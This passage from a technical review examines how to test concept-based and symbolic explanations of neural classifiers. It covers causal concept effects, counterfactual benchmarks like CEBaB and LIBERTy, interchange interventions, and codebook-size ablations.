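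Retraining therefore measures whether the remaining symbols contain enough information for the task, not whether the original classifier used the deleted ones. It can be the right test when the aim is to stop any later classifier from using certain information, because it shows what a new classifier can still learn. In the same thesis, for example, Jourdan edits representations of people's biographies to remove concepts that help to predict gender, then trains a new classifier to predict their occupations.

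## Checking the stated effect of a concept against the measured effect

A classifier sorts pictures of coloured shapes by colour alone, putting red shapes in class A and blue shapes in class B. The 1,000 test pictures show 500 squares, 490 of them red, and 500 circles, 490 of them blue. According to one explanation, the classifier chooses A for squares and B for circles. This explanation matches the classifier on 980 pictures, or 98%, but it names the wrong concept.

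Changing one property while holding the other fixed exposes the mistake:

| Change to a picture of a red square | Classifier's score for A | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour it blue | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |
| Redraw it as a red circle | stays at 1 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Deleting the whole shape would not have helped, because that removes the colour as well.

### The causal concept effect

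The measured quantity in this comparison is the causal concept effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, credit it to a 2019 paper by Goyal, Shalit and Kim. For a concept C that changes from value c to value c′, it is

average effect = (average of f(X) with C set to c′) − (average of f(X) with C set to c)

Setting a concept's value can give a different result from comparing inputs that already differ in it. The classifier puts 98% of squares and 2% of circles in A, a difference of 0.96. But redrawing every circle as a square of the same colour would change none of its classifications, so the causal effect of shape is 0. The effect of changing blue to red is 1.

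There is also a version for a single input:

effect on x = f(x′) − f(x)

where x′ is the input that would have existed in place of x if C had had the value c′. The average can hide effects that this version reveals. If a change raises a score by 0.4 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average effect is zero.

The changed input x′ has to be a true counterfactual that keeps everything that doesn't depend on C and changes everything that does. If an artist redraws a red square as a circle but uses slightly purple paint, the score for A may fall because of the paint.

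To find the effect that a symbolic explanation states, an analyst can set the symbol for C to its new value by hand and recompute the surrogate's output. Running the whole explanation on x′ and comparing s(E(x′)) with s(E(x)) is a weaker test because it can miss a misnamed symbol. If the symbol named "square" actually responds to red, the surrogate will still follow the classifier perfectly through every change.

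### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* was the first large collection of natural texts for this kind of test. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, without changing the rest. This produced 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended one. The measured effect is the difference between a classifier's scores for two versions of a review. An explanation's error is the average distance between its stated effects and the measured effects.

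A concept's effect on the classifier may differ from its effect in the data. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the predictions of BERT, a language model trained to predict those ratings, by 1.42 stars. A faithful explanation of BERT has to give the effect as 1.42 stars.

The best method in 2022 was a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired labels and uses the classifier's scores for that review as its estimate for the edited text. Only two of the other methods matched it on any of three distance measures, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not. ConceptSHAP's result is striking because the same four concepts had high completeness scores. The comparison was uneven, though, because the baseline uses the concept's new value, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP give the same estimate whether the edit makes the review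 positive about the food or removes any mention of it.

Human edits are also imperfect counterfactuals. Many edits in *CEBaB* replaced most of the review's text, and nobody knows what the reviewer would have written if the food alone had been different.

### Generating the counterfactual with the text

LIBERTy avoids this problem by generating the original texts itself, so that it can repeat the process with one concept changed. Each of its datasets starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which every concept depends on other concepts and on a random number. The language model GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text. It also receives a template, which gives the text its structure, and a persona with some personal details about the author. Toker and colleagues removed randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words, so the same instructions should always produce the same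 text. They create a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Keep the random numbers, template and persona of the original text.
2. Set one concept to a new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In one of their examples, a male African American nurse who works in psychiatry becomes a woman who works in intensive care. The department changes because of this equation:

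department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + random number

The result is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and the code for African American is 0. If the random number is 0.8, the man's result is 1.7, which rounds to 2, and the woman's is 1.2, which rounds to 1.

An editor who changed only the nurse's gender would have left the nurse in psychiatry. That edit would have missed about half of the effect, because gender and department have equal weights in the equation for the risk of violence. The equations don't have to describe real nurses accurately, because the test only measures how the classifier responds to the texts.

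| Dataset | Text | Classes | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no violence, verbal, physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | applicant's personal statement | three levels of quality | 998 |

Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for the classifier and 500 for the explanation method. Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers, all based on models released before 2025. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the tasks and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions.

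### Two ways to score an explanation

The stated and measured effects are each a vector with one number per class. LIBERTy's error distance is the mean of three distances between these vectors. The first compares only their directions, the second compares only their lengths, and the third is the Euclidean distance.

Its other measure, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which an explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their measured effects. Suppose better education raises an applicant's probability of the top grade by 0.30, and volunteering raises it by 0.05. An explanation that gives 0.12 and 0.04 has the right order despite the wrong sizes, while one that gives 0.04 and 0.12 has the wrong order. The score averages these comparisons over all classes, texts and pairs of changes.

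Comparing the order of the effects avoids the units problem in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, because multiplying all of an explanation's numbers by the same positive constant does not change their order. But this method penalizes reversing effects of 0.051 and 0.050 as much as reversing effects of 0.30 and 0.05.

### Which methods came closest

The most successful methods refined *CEBaB*'s baseline. They find the three texts most similar to the original that already have the new concept value, and compare the classifier's scores for these texts with its scores for the original. They differ in how they measure similarity. The table gives averages over the datasets and classifiers.

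| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a DeBERTa network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
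| Texts edited by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method's lead depends heavily on the classifier. When the classifier was itself a DeBERTa network trained on the task, the best method's error was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for matching by concept probabilities. For GPT-4o, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52. For Llama-3.1, the best method was hardly better than matching by a general sentence model. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from using a near copy of the classifier to measure similarity. Analysts who can see a classifier's activations could use those instead.

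The poor result for edited texts reverses an earlier finding on *CEBaB*, where edits by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit texts much as people do, so their edits did well on *CEBaB*, where human edits were the reference. Another possible reason is that the matched texts and LIBERTy's counterfactuals all come from GPT-4o, while Gemini's edits may introduce a different style.

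The choice of prompt for Gemini also raised the error slightly. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and used the one they describe as best, which had an error of 0.57, but in their own results another prompt had an error of 0.54. The best matching method had an error of about 0.28 on the same data and classifiers, about half the error of either prompt.

They also tested rankings of concepts by overall importance. The best matching method put 78% to 88% of pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP ordered only 33% to 45% correctly, so reversing its ranking would probably have improved it. This may be partly because ConceptSHAP focuses on accuracy.

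None of the methods in the table produces a compact set of symbols. Matching is still a useful baseline for symbolic explanations. If an explanation predicts effects less accurately than matching, which uses a few similar texts, there is little reason to accept it as a description of the classifier.

### What the measured effects include

GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so the wording can change in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. In the nurse example, the interviewer greets the man by name but not the woman. LIBERTy counts such differences as part of the concept's effect because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. Someone who wants to know how a classifier responds to gender alone may not want to count them.

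Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility. They found the intended concept values in 94% of cases overall but in only 85% for the CVs, so the CV results deserve the most caution.

The measurements can also show that a plausible guess about a classifier is wrong. In the nurse interviews, changing the nurse's race shifted GPT-4o's output more than any other classifier's, so an explanation that assumed GPT-4o was insensitive to race would have been wrong there. That assumption would have been plausible because an applicant's gender affected GPT-4o less than it affected the trained classifiers, and Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's developers trained it to ignore such traits.

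### Approximate counterfactuals for time series

Real data seldom come with a known generating process. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates the counterfactuals for time series (sequences of measurements). It trains a sparse autoencoder on the series instead of on a classifier's activations. To estimate a concept's effect, it changes that concept's score, decodes the scores into a new series, and runs the classifier on the result. This requires no access to the classifier's internals.

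They prove that the estimated effects preserve the order of the true average effects under two assumptions:

- The classifier gives nearly the same output for a decoded series as for the original.
- After a concept change, its output for the decoded series differs from its output for the true counterfactual by at most ε on average, where ε is small enough.

Both estimated effects subtract the same output for the unchanged series, so that output cancels when we compare them. Each of the two remaining outputs is wrong by at most ε, so the difference between the estimated effects is wrong by at most 2ε. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.20, the estimates will rank them correctly as long as ε is below 0.05.

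Nobody can measure ε without true counterfactuals. An autoencoder trained on the pictures of coloured shapes might use one concept for red squares and another for blue circles, because that describes nearly all the pictures with a single active concept each. Changing the "square" concept would then change the colour too, and the estimated effect of shape would be close to 1 when the true effect is 0. This would violate the proof's second assumption, although the proof itself would still be correct. Researchers could measure ε directly with generated data like LIBERTy's.

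### Swapping a value inside the network

Some symbolic explanations are small programs with intermediate steps. Changing the input can't fully test these steps, because programs with different steps can give the same output for every input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests the steps with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run to another.

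Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed program first computes x + y and then adds z, and the hypothesis is that a certain group of neurons, L, holds x + y. The test works as follows:

1. Run the program on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The intermediate value is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The intermediate value is 9.
3. Repeat the base run with 9 in place of 3. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
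4. Do the same in the network. Copy the activations of L from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12.

One swap proves little, and this one is particularly weak. If L held y + z instead, the network would output 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source input of (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
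|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a program describes a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to match the program under swaps.

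A swap tests whether the network uses a value, not only whether the value is present in the activations. A linear classifier can often find a concept direction for information the network never uses, but copying that information from one run to another has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A tree-shaped program had produced the correct labels. A network based on BERT reached 88% accuracy, and its responses to swaps partly matched the program's. An older type of network reached only 46% and showed no such match.

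### A mapping that can match almost any program

A network may spread one value over many neurons, so a test that swaps whole neurons can fail even when the program is right. Later versions of the test therefore learn an invertible mapping φ from the activations to new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and map back with φ⁻¹.

For example, suppose the value is the sum of two activations. In sum and difference coordinates, a base activation of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and a source activation of (2, 6) becomes (8, −4). Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives (8, 2), which corresponds to an activation of (5, 3). The sum has changed from 4 to 8, and the difference is still 2.

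Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes meaningless if φ can be any invertible function. A perfect mapping then exists between almost any network and any program for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
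- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the program's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This is because the activations still identify the input. A flexible enough φ can recover the input from them and set coordinates so that every swap leads to an activation with the required output. The mapping then performs the program's computation, much as a trained surrogate can perform the classifier's.

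They also showed that networks can learn such mappings in practice. In one task, the model is given text that introduces two people and must then name the recipient in a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to". The program first determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. With a flexible mapping, the results of swaps matched the program perfectly, even in untrained Pythia language models. On a task of judging whether pairs of objects are equal, the match was over 80% in an untrained network.

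For one of the three programs on the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping, probably because the flexible mapping was still too small. Accuracy on the sentence task was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. The mapping had apparently memorised the training names, which is a good reason to test on new inputs.

### Restricting the mapping

Researchers usually answer this objection by allowing only linear mappings, or only rotations. Some evidence supports this restriction. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for a linear mapping rose roughly as the model learned the sentence task, while an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear mappings. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's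 own accuracy, so even the linear mapping may have learned part of the task itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that whether a network implements a program depends on which mappings are allowed, but argues that a useful explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a network that really compares two objects should still work on arrows after learning from shapes and faces. A mapping that reflects how the network works is more likely to predict this than one that only fits the examples. According to the paper, there was no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a value non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do store some values that way, and a linear mapping would miss them.

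Interpreting a score from swaps also requires stating clearly what each part of the network represents. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and a program respond alike to corresponding changes, this may not show where the network represents each of the program's values.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear mappings also have a serious weakness. They can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working concept. For example, a language model might have an extra neuron g that records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but no later neuron takes g as input. Another direction, n, controls the verb. The model predicts "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. When the subject is a single man or woman, n is −0.5.

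We can instead use g + n and g − n as coordinates, which rotates and rescales the original ones. The man has coordinates (−1.5, −0.5) and the woman (0.5, 1.5). Copying the woman's first coordinate into the man's run gives (0.5, −0.5), which corresponds to g = 0 and n = 0.5, and the model now predicts "are". The swap makes it seem that gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses g.

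Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia-1b without adding a neuron. Rotations alone produced only a weak effect, but a general linear mapping of just two coordinates produced a strong one. A simple check in this case is to change the input. Replacing "man" with "woman" does not make a competent model choose "are".

Changing the input is less helpful when the program gives the right answers. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible program for this task records whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11, so copying the second carry into the first sum should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. A linear mapping achieved such swaps with high accuracy. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two directions the mapping had found, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% when they removed two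 random directions.

The small drop suggests that the model hardly needs those directions for addition, though it may have compensated for their loss. The positions of ordinary activations are further evidence. In real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the carry example, ordinary sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the swaps changed the answer along another at right angles to it. The mapping had connected a direction that detects the carry with one that changes the answer. The model itself does not connect them, which high accuracy on swaps could not show.

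## Varying the number of symbols in a codebook

The tests described so far judge an explanation with a fixed number of symbols. To find out how many it needs, an analyst has to build versions with different numbers of symbols and run the same test on each. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Codebooks are the easiest explanations to test this way because the analyst sets the number of entries before training.

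### How to run the ablation

1. Choose the sizes. Doubling each time (16, 32, 64 and so on) covers a wide range in a few runs.
2. Train a new codebook at each size, or train one large codebook and remove entries from it.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the classifier, the layer, the number of dimensions per entry, the type of surrogate and the amount of training.
4. Repeat each size with several random seeds, which determine the starting values and the order of the training data.
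5. Choose a size on one set of inputs and report its agreement on another.
6. For each size, record how many entries were available, how many the surrogate used, and how many occur in a typical input.

Training a new codebook with 32 entries helps to show whether any set of 32 entries is enough. Cutting a trained codebook from 64 entries to 32 shows whether the explanation still works without half of its existing symbols. The second test is usually harder to pass because the remaining entries were learned alongside the removed ones. The analyst should also refit the surrogate after the cut, since it will otherwise receive combinations of symbols that were absent from its training data.

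A codebook can also be enlarged either by adding new entries to the trained ones or by replacing them all. *Group-Wise Optimization for Self-Extensible Codebooks in Vector Quantized Models* (2025) tests both options on codebooks for reconstructing images. Doubling the codebook's size improved the reconstructions either way, but according to the paper, adding too many untrained entries can make them worse.

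A larger codebook also stores more numbers if each entry keeps the same number of dimensions. An analyst could instead keep the total fixed by giving each entry fewer dimensions as the codebook grows. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), cutting the dimensions from 64 to 16 and adding entries to compensate improved the rebuilt images. Fixing the dimensions and fixing the total can therefore produce different curves for the same classifier.

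*Lightweight Road Environment Segmentation using Vector Quantization* (2025) tried several codebook sizes in a network that labels the parts of a road scene. Performance varied slightly, which the paper attributes to random starting values rather than codebook size. That is plausible, but confirming it requires several runs at the same size to measure how much the results vary by chance. Using a limited number of test inputs adds further uncertainty. At 90% agreement on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point.

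Using separate inputs to choose a codebook and to report its agreement matters because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Suppose five codebooks each have a true agreement of 89%, measured with a standard error of 1 point. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 90% or more is about 58%. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 60% of its labelled images to learn explanations, 20% to choose settings and 20% to report results.

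The number of symbols per input affects how much information the surrogate receives. If an image network's last layer has a 4 × 4 grid of positions, each image gets 16 symbols, some of them repeated. Even a two-entry codebook then allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different grids.

### Utilisation and perplexity

Training often leaves part of a codebook unused. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, measure this in two ways:

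utilisation = (number of entries selected at least once) / k

perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of activations that go to entry i. Perplexity is 1 if a single entry takes every activation and k if all the entries are equally common. It is roughly the number of entries in regular use. For four entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is about 3.4.

Utilisation and perplexity are both necessary. In an example from Fang and colleagues, all ten entries are in use, so utilisation is 100%, but perplexity is 10 if the entries are equally common and only 1.02 if one entry accounts for nearly all uses. Perplexity alone isn't enough either, since a value of 5 could come from a codebook of five entries or one of a thousand in which 995 are unused.

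Fang and colleagues trained codebooks to rebuild photographs of faces. The table compares the standard training method with theirs, which also trains the entries to match the distribution of the activations.

| Codebook size | Standard: utilisation | Standard: perplexity | Standard: error | Matched: utilisation | Matched: perplexity | Matched: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.8% | 527 | 0.0119 | 100% | 15,713 | 0.0093 |
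| 50,000 | 1.2% | 517 | 0.0120 | 100% | 47,496 | 0.0089 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 481 | 0.0118 | 100% | 93,153 | 0.0083 |

With the standard method, the codebook grew sixfold, but the number of entries in use stayed at about 600 and the reconstruction error hardly changed. When every entry was in use, the error fell each time the codebook grew. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the standard method's results that extra symbols don't help, because the network never used them. These codebooks reconstruct images rather than explain a classifier, but the same mistake is possible when measuring how well an explanation agrees with a classifier.

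Performance can stay flat as a codebook grows for reasons other than unused entries. *FORGE* (2025) learns a codebook for describing optimisation problems and finds no significant difference between codebook sizes in how well it groups similar problems. The paper mentions unused entries as a general reason why larger codebooks may not help, but attributes this result to the grouping task, which seems less sensitive to codebook size than prediction is.

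Both measures count two nearly identical entries as two symbols if the entries are equally common. Kim and Yoo (2026) found in *ArcVQ-VAE* that standard training leaves many entries so close together that they are redundant. Merging the closest pairs and measuring the surrogate's agreement again would show whether that agreement depends on keeping the entries separate.

Utilisation also depends on the size of the sample. A thousand images with 16 positions each give 16,000 activations, so the measured utilisation of a codebook with 100,000 entries can't exceed 16%.

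### When extra symbols can lower agreement

If each symbol has its own score, as a thresholded concept does, adding a symbol leaves the other scores unchanged. A surrogate that does not use the new score can make the same predictions as before, so the best possible agreement with the classifier cannot fall.

Codebook entries are different because each activation is assigned only to the nearest entry, so a new entry takes activations from the others. Suppose an activation is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the classifier chooses cab below 5 and zebra above it. A codebook with entries at 0 and 10 divides the activations at exactly 5, which allows 100% agreement. Adding an entry at 5 moves every activation between 2.5 and 7.5 to that entry, and the classifier labels half of these cab and half zebra. Whichever class the surrogate gives the new entry, it disagrees with the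 classifier on half of these activations, so agreement falls to 75%.

Enlarging a codebook can't lower the best possible surrogate's agreement with the classifier if the new symbols only subdivide the old ones. For example, if a larger codebook splits "wheel" into "front wheel" and "back wheel" and changes nothing else, the surrogate can treat both as "wheel" and agree with the classifier as often as before.

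A similar argument applies to separately trained codebooks. Adding an entry so far away that no activation is assigned to it turns a codebook of k entries into one of k + 1 without changing its output. The best codebook of k + 1 entries must therefore allow at least as much agreement as the best one of k, so the larger size can't by itself explain a drop in measured agreement. Training may have found a poor codebook, the surrogate may have overfitted, or the drop may be due to chance.

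### The smallest possible vocabulary

Suppose the surrogate knows only which of M symbols are present in an image. Each symbol is present or absent, which gives 2ᴹ combinations. At least one symbol must be present, because every position receives an entry, so 2ᴹ − 1 combinations remain. Giving each of N classes its own combination requires

2ᴹ − 1 ≥ N

This is the same as 2ᴹ > N, or M > log₂ N. The smallest whole number that satisfies it is

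M = floor(log₂ N) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down. For ten classes, three symbols give only 7 combinations, while four give 15, so the minimum is 4. Two or three classes need 2 symbols, and 1,000 classes need 10.

A vocabulary of this size may reveal nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions, even if the surrogate agrees with the classifier perfectly. Four symbols could represent the binary digits of the class number, so that symbols 1 and 3 together mean class 5.

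The formula also depends on what the surrogate receives. If it gets only one symbol per input, the minimum rises to N. If it can count how often each symbol occurs, it may need fewer symbols than the formula gives. For example, with two symbols in a grid of 16 positions, one symbol can occur from 0 to 16 times, which is enough to distinguish 17 classes.

### A tree of symbols

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Robust Hierarchical Symbolic Explanations in Hyperbolic Space for Image Classification*, Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues combined this formula with an ablation. Their surrogate arranges its symbols in a three-level tree. An earlier version of the work, *Hierarchical Symbolic Reasoning in Hyperbolic Space for Deep Discriminative Models* (2022), covered handwritten digits (MNIST) and animal faces (AFHQ). The 2023 paper added photographs of objects and animals (STL10) and chest X-rays (MIMIC).

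The surrogate works as follows:

1. It takes the classifier's activations at 16 positions in a 4 × 4 grid and compresses each one, from 64 numbers to 8 for digits and from 1,024 to 32 for animal faces.
2. It replaces each compressed activation with the nearest entry in an ordinary codebook, then maps that entry to a point in hyperbolic space. These points are the bottom-level symbols.
3. It forms each middle-level symbol by combining several bottom-level ones, and each top-level symbol by combining middle-level ones. Weights that can only be 0 or 1 determine which symbols it combines.
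4. It moves each position up the tree by choosing the nearest symbol at every level.
5. A linear layer predicts the class from the top-level symbols.

Each of the 16 positions produces a chain, so an image has at most 16 different chains. A chain works like a rule. For example, an image might be classified as a cat because it contains an ear, the ear is part of a face, and the face is part of a cat. The real symbols have no names, so a reader has to work out their meaning from pictures that highlight the relevant regions.

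Hyperbolic space suits trees because it has much more room near its edge than ordinary space does. The Poincaré model represents it as the inside of a disc or ball of radius 1, with distance

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)])

Two points at 0 and 0.1 on a line through the centre are 0.20 apart by this measure. Points at 0.85 and 0.95 are 1.15 apart, although the ordinary distance between them is also 0.1. A tree can therefore have a few general symbols near the centre and many specific ones spread around the edge.

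The training objective is the sum of three terms:

- **Distillation loss:** the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the surrogate's, which is small when the surrogate gives a high probability to the classifier's answer.
- **Quantisation loss:** the squared distance between the compressed activations and their codebook entries. One part of this term moves the entries towards the activations, and another moves the activations towards the entries.
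- **Poincaré loss:** Σ exp(d) over linked pairs of symbols, divided by Σ exp(d) over unlinked pairs. This brings linked symbols together and pushes the others apart.

Santhirasekaram and colleagues looked for the smallest codebooks that still reproduced at least 90% of the classifier's predictions. They called this agreement "knowledge distillation accuracy". The formula gave the lower limit for the top level.

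The supplement to *Robust Hierarchical Symbolic Explanations in Hyperbolic Space for Image Classification* contains the results for digits and animal faces. The tables give the agreement for each setting, with the sizes of the bottom, middle and top codebooks in the column headings. "Hyperboloid" is another way of writing coordinates in hyperbolic space, and "Euclidean" is ordinary space.

| MNIST: geometry and dimensions | 512, 64, 4 | 256, 64, 4 | 256, 32, 4 | 128, 32, 4 | 64, 16, 4 |
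|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré, 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Poincaré, 4 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Poincaré, 16 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Hyperboloid, 2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hyperboloid, 4 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Hyperboloid, 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Euclidean, 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Euclidean, 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
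| Euclidean, 16 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

| AFHQ: geometry and dimensions | 512, 64, 2 | 256, 64, 2 | 256, 32, 2 | 128, 32, 2 | 64, 16, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré, 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Poincaré, 4 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Poincaré, 16 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Hyperboloid, 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hyperboloid, 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
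| Hyperboloid, 16 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Euclidean, 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Euclidean, 4 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Euclidean, 16 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

### The minimum depends on the dimension

In two-dimensional Poincaré space, agreement on MNIST is 0.92, 0.94, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.85 for the five settings, ordered from largest codebooks to smallest. The third setting fails the 90% rule, but the smaller fourth setting passes. An analyst who started with the largest codebooks and stopped at the first failure would have chosen codebook sizes of 256, 64 and 4. Checking every setting leads to 128, 32 and 4, the sizes Santhirasekaram and colleagues chose.

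With 16 dimensions, even the smallest codebooks reach 0.94. The next table applies the 90% rule to every combination of geometry and dimension.

| Geometry and dimensions | Smallest passing codebooks, MNIST | Smallest passing codebooks, AFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré, 2 | 128, 32, 4 | 256, 64, 2 |
| Poincaré, 4 | 128, 32, 4 | 256, 64, 2 |
| Poincaré, 16 | 64, 16, 4 | 128, 32, 2 |
| Hyperboloid, 2 | 64, 16, 4 | 256, 64, 2 |
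| Hyperboloid, 4 | 128, 32, 4 | 64, 16, 2 |
| Hyperboloid, 16 | 64, 16, 4 | 64, 16, 2 |
| Euclidean, 2 | none | none |
| Euclidean, 4 | 128, 32, 4 | 256, 64, 2 |
| Euclidean, 16 | 64, 16, 4 | 128, 32, 2 |

For the same animal-face classifier, the "minimum" total ranges from 82 to 322 symbols, and no setting passes in two-dimensional Euclidean space. The number of symbols a classifier needs therefore also depends on the dimension, the geometry and the type of surrogate, and any claim about that number has to state all three.

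Dimension matters partly because the surrogate's last step is linear. With enough dimensions, the linear layer can give each of the four top-level symbols any weight for each class. In two dimensions, the four symbols are points on a plane, and setting the weights for three of them fixes the weight of the fourth. Low agreement may then reflect this restriction rather than a lack of symbols. Replacing the linear layer with a table of separate weights for each symbol and class would remove the restriction.

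Using fewer dimensions also makes the symbols harder to tell apart. Santhirasekaram and colleagues measured how much the image regions for different bottom-level symbols overlap, using the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical regions. For animal faces in Poincaré space, the average fell from 0.46 with two dimensions to 0.17 with 16. In Euclidean space, it fell from 0.72 to 0.28.

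Some of the differences between settings come from training. Poincaré and hyperboloid coordinates describe the same space, so the surrogate can represent the same things in either. Yet the results differ by as much as 9 points (0.83 and 0.92 for the smallest AFHQ codebooks with 16 dimensions). Santhirasekaram and colleagues found hyperboloid coordinates more stable in training. Each cell in their tables is a single figure with no spread across seeds, so a difference as small as that between 0.89 and 0.90 may not be meaningful.

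Averaging over the nine combinations of geometry and dimension reduces this noise. The table shows the average change in agreement at each step, in percentage points.

| Step | MNIST | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom level from 512 to 256 | +2 | +1 |
| Middle level from 64 to 32 | −1 | −6 |
| Bottom level from 256 to 128 | 0 | +1 |
| Bottom level from 128 to 64 and middle level from 32 to 16 | −5 | −5 |

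Halving the bottom level to 256 and then to 128 did no harm on either dataset. For animal faces, the harmful change was halving the middle level. Codebooks of 128, 64 and 2 might therefore have done as well as the 256 and 64 that Santhirasekaram and colleagues chose, but they didn't test that combination. They also didn't report how many entries the surrogate used, so some bottom-level symbols may have gone unused.

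The number of top-level symbols never varied within a dataset, so the ablation can't show how many the surrogate needs. The list of chosen sizes gives three for AFHQ, although every AFHQ codebook in the sweep had two. Santhirasekaram and colleagues expect that more complex datasets may need more symbols than the formula's minimum, because a class may not always produce the same combination of symbols.

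The 90% rule also failed on half of the datasets. In Poincaré space, agreement with 2, 4 and 16 dimensions was 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88 on STL10, and 0.78, 0.83 and 0.84 on MIMIC. The paper still lists minimum codebook sizes of 256, 64 and 4 for STL10, and 256, 64 and 2 for MIMIC, even though none of them reached 90%. Larger codebooks might have reached it, or the surrogate's maximum agreement on these datasets might be below 90%.

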